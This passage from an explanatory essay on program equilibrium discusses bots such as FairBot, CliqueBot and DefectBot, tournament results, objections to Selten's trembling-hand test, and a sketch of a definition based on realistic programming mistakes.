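Conditional strategies did well in Glass's tournament, where Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions. The winner, Mirror, is a prose version of FairBot that shares with a strategy if that strategy would share with Mirror. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last. For Glass's example sum, sharing gives the other player about five times what the sharer gives up, so a strategy loses about five times as much when another player misreads it and takes as it gains by wrongly taking from someone.

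The ranking depends on that ratio. With the same decisions but the running payoffs, where the benefit of cooperating is only twice what the cooperator gives up, Cooperation coalition wins with 20 points from nine games and Mirror comes third with 17. Cooperation coalition shares with only three of the nine strategies, and it takes from the one that always shares.

### Arguments for and against Selten's test

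These contests support one argument for Selten's test, that authors do submit programs they didn't intend. The test also gives a definite answer once we have listed the programs. Economists have had half a century to study it and its variants. *Distance-based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (2020) discusses several stronger versions, including one from 2005 that is already called "robust equilibrium".

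Selten's test takes the probability of mistakes to zero, but in practice mistakes are not that rare. One faulty entry among 21 is already an error rate of nearly 5%. The test also doesn't measure how much payoff the players lose to mistakes, which is why mutual CliqueBot can pass.

Another objection is that we rarely know a game's payoffs exactly, so we should hesitate to reject an equilibrium if we couldn't also reject it in an almost identical game. Block and Levine, who leave refinements such as Selten's aside, cite a 1988 paper by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine that makes this argument.

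In the two-program game with DefectBot and FairBot, for example, mutual DefectBot fails Selten's test only because an author can switch to FairBot without lowering their payoff. If running FairBot lowered that payoff by a millionth of a point, mutual DefectBot would be a strict equilibrium and would pass every version of the test. Nobody could measure payoffs accurately enough to know which of these two games the authors were playing.

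The test can also be hard to carry out. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) notes that with three or more players, checking whether a given set of strategies passes is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large games. Checking for a Nash equilibrium is easy by comparison. Two-player games are more manageable, but the list of possible programs is still far too long. Even a limit of 300 characters allows about 10⁵⁹³ different texts, and somebody would have to work out what each one does.

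### What a better definition would specify

The results of Selten's test depend on which mistakes we assume. We could make any equilibrium pass by assuming that authors often submit, by accident, a program that rewards it. A better definition would specify, before anyone chooses an equilibrium to test, how likely an author who intends any given program is to submit each other program instead.

The probabilities of different mistakes should reflect how people write programs. Extra spaces, reversed conditions, leftover test code and copied samples are likely mistakes, but a program that cooperates only with the exact text of DefectBot is an unlikely one. For trained programs, we would need to know how training fails. Todorov and colleagues found that when players' responses to each other started at zero, training often failed to find cooperation that their model could represent, so a program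 that ignores its opponent is a likely mistake in that setting.

The definition would also need to specify how programs misread each other, including whether a program repeats the same mistake and whether its opponent can foresee it.

Finally, it could use realistic error rates and set two limits, one on how much an author could gain by changing programs and one on how much the mistakes may cost. Suppose each author has a 5% chance of submitting a harmless rewording of the intended program, a 1% chance of submitting a CooperateBot left over from testing, and a 1% chance of submitting DefectBot. This table shows how a correctly submitted program does against an opponent who intends the same program, and how the best alternative does among CooperateBot and the other programs listed:

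| Program both authors intend | Payoff without mistakes | Payoff with mistakes | Best alternative with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1.95 | 1.02 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

If both limits are 0.02, mutual CliqueBot fails because its authors lose 0.05 to mistakes, and the other three pairs pass. This matches the usual opinion that FairBot is robust and CliqueBot is fragile. Small changes in payoffs matter less too. If each proof search cost 0.01, for example, the same three pairs would still pass. (The definition, the limits and the error rates are illustrations and do not come from a published paper.)

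Mutual defection passes as well, and realistic mistakes make it hard to exclude. Under Myerson's test, it fails only because accidental FairBots are treated as far more likely than accidental CooperateBots. But someone writing a one-line program is unlikely to write a proof search by accident. They are much more likely to write CooperateBot instead of DefectBot, since the two differ by a single word, and accidental CooperateBots make defection more profitable. Oesterheld points out that researchers want equilibria to have good outcomes as well as be robust, and a definition based on realistic mistakes would have to require good outcomes separately.
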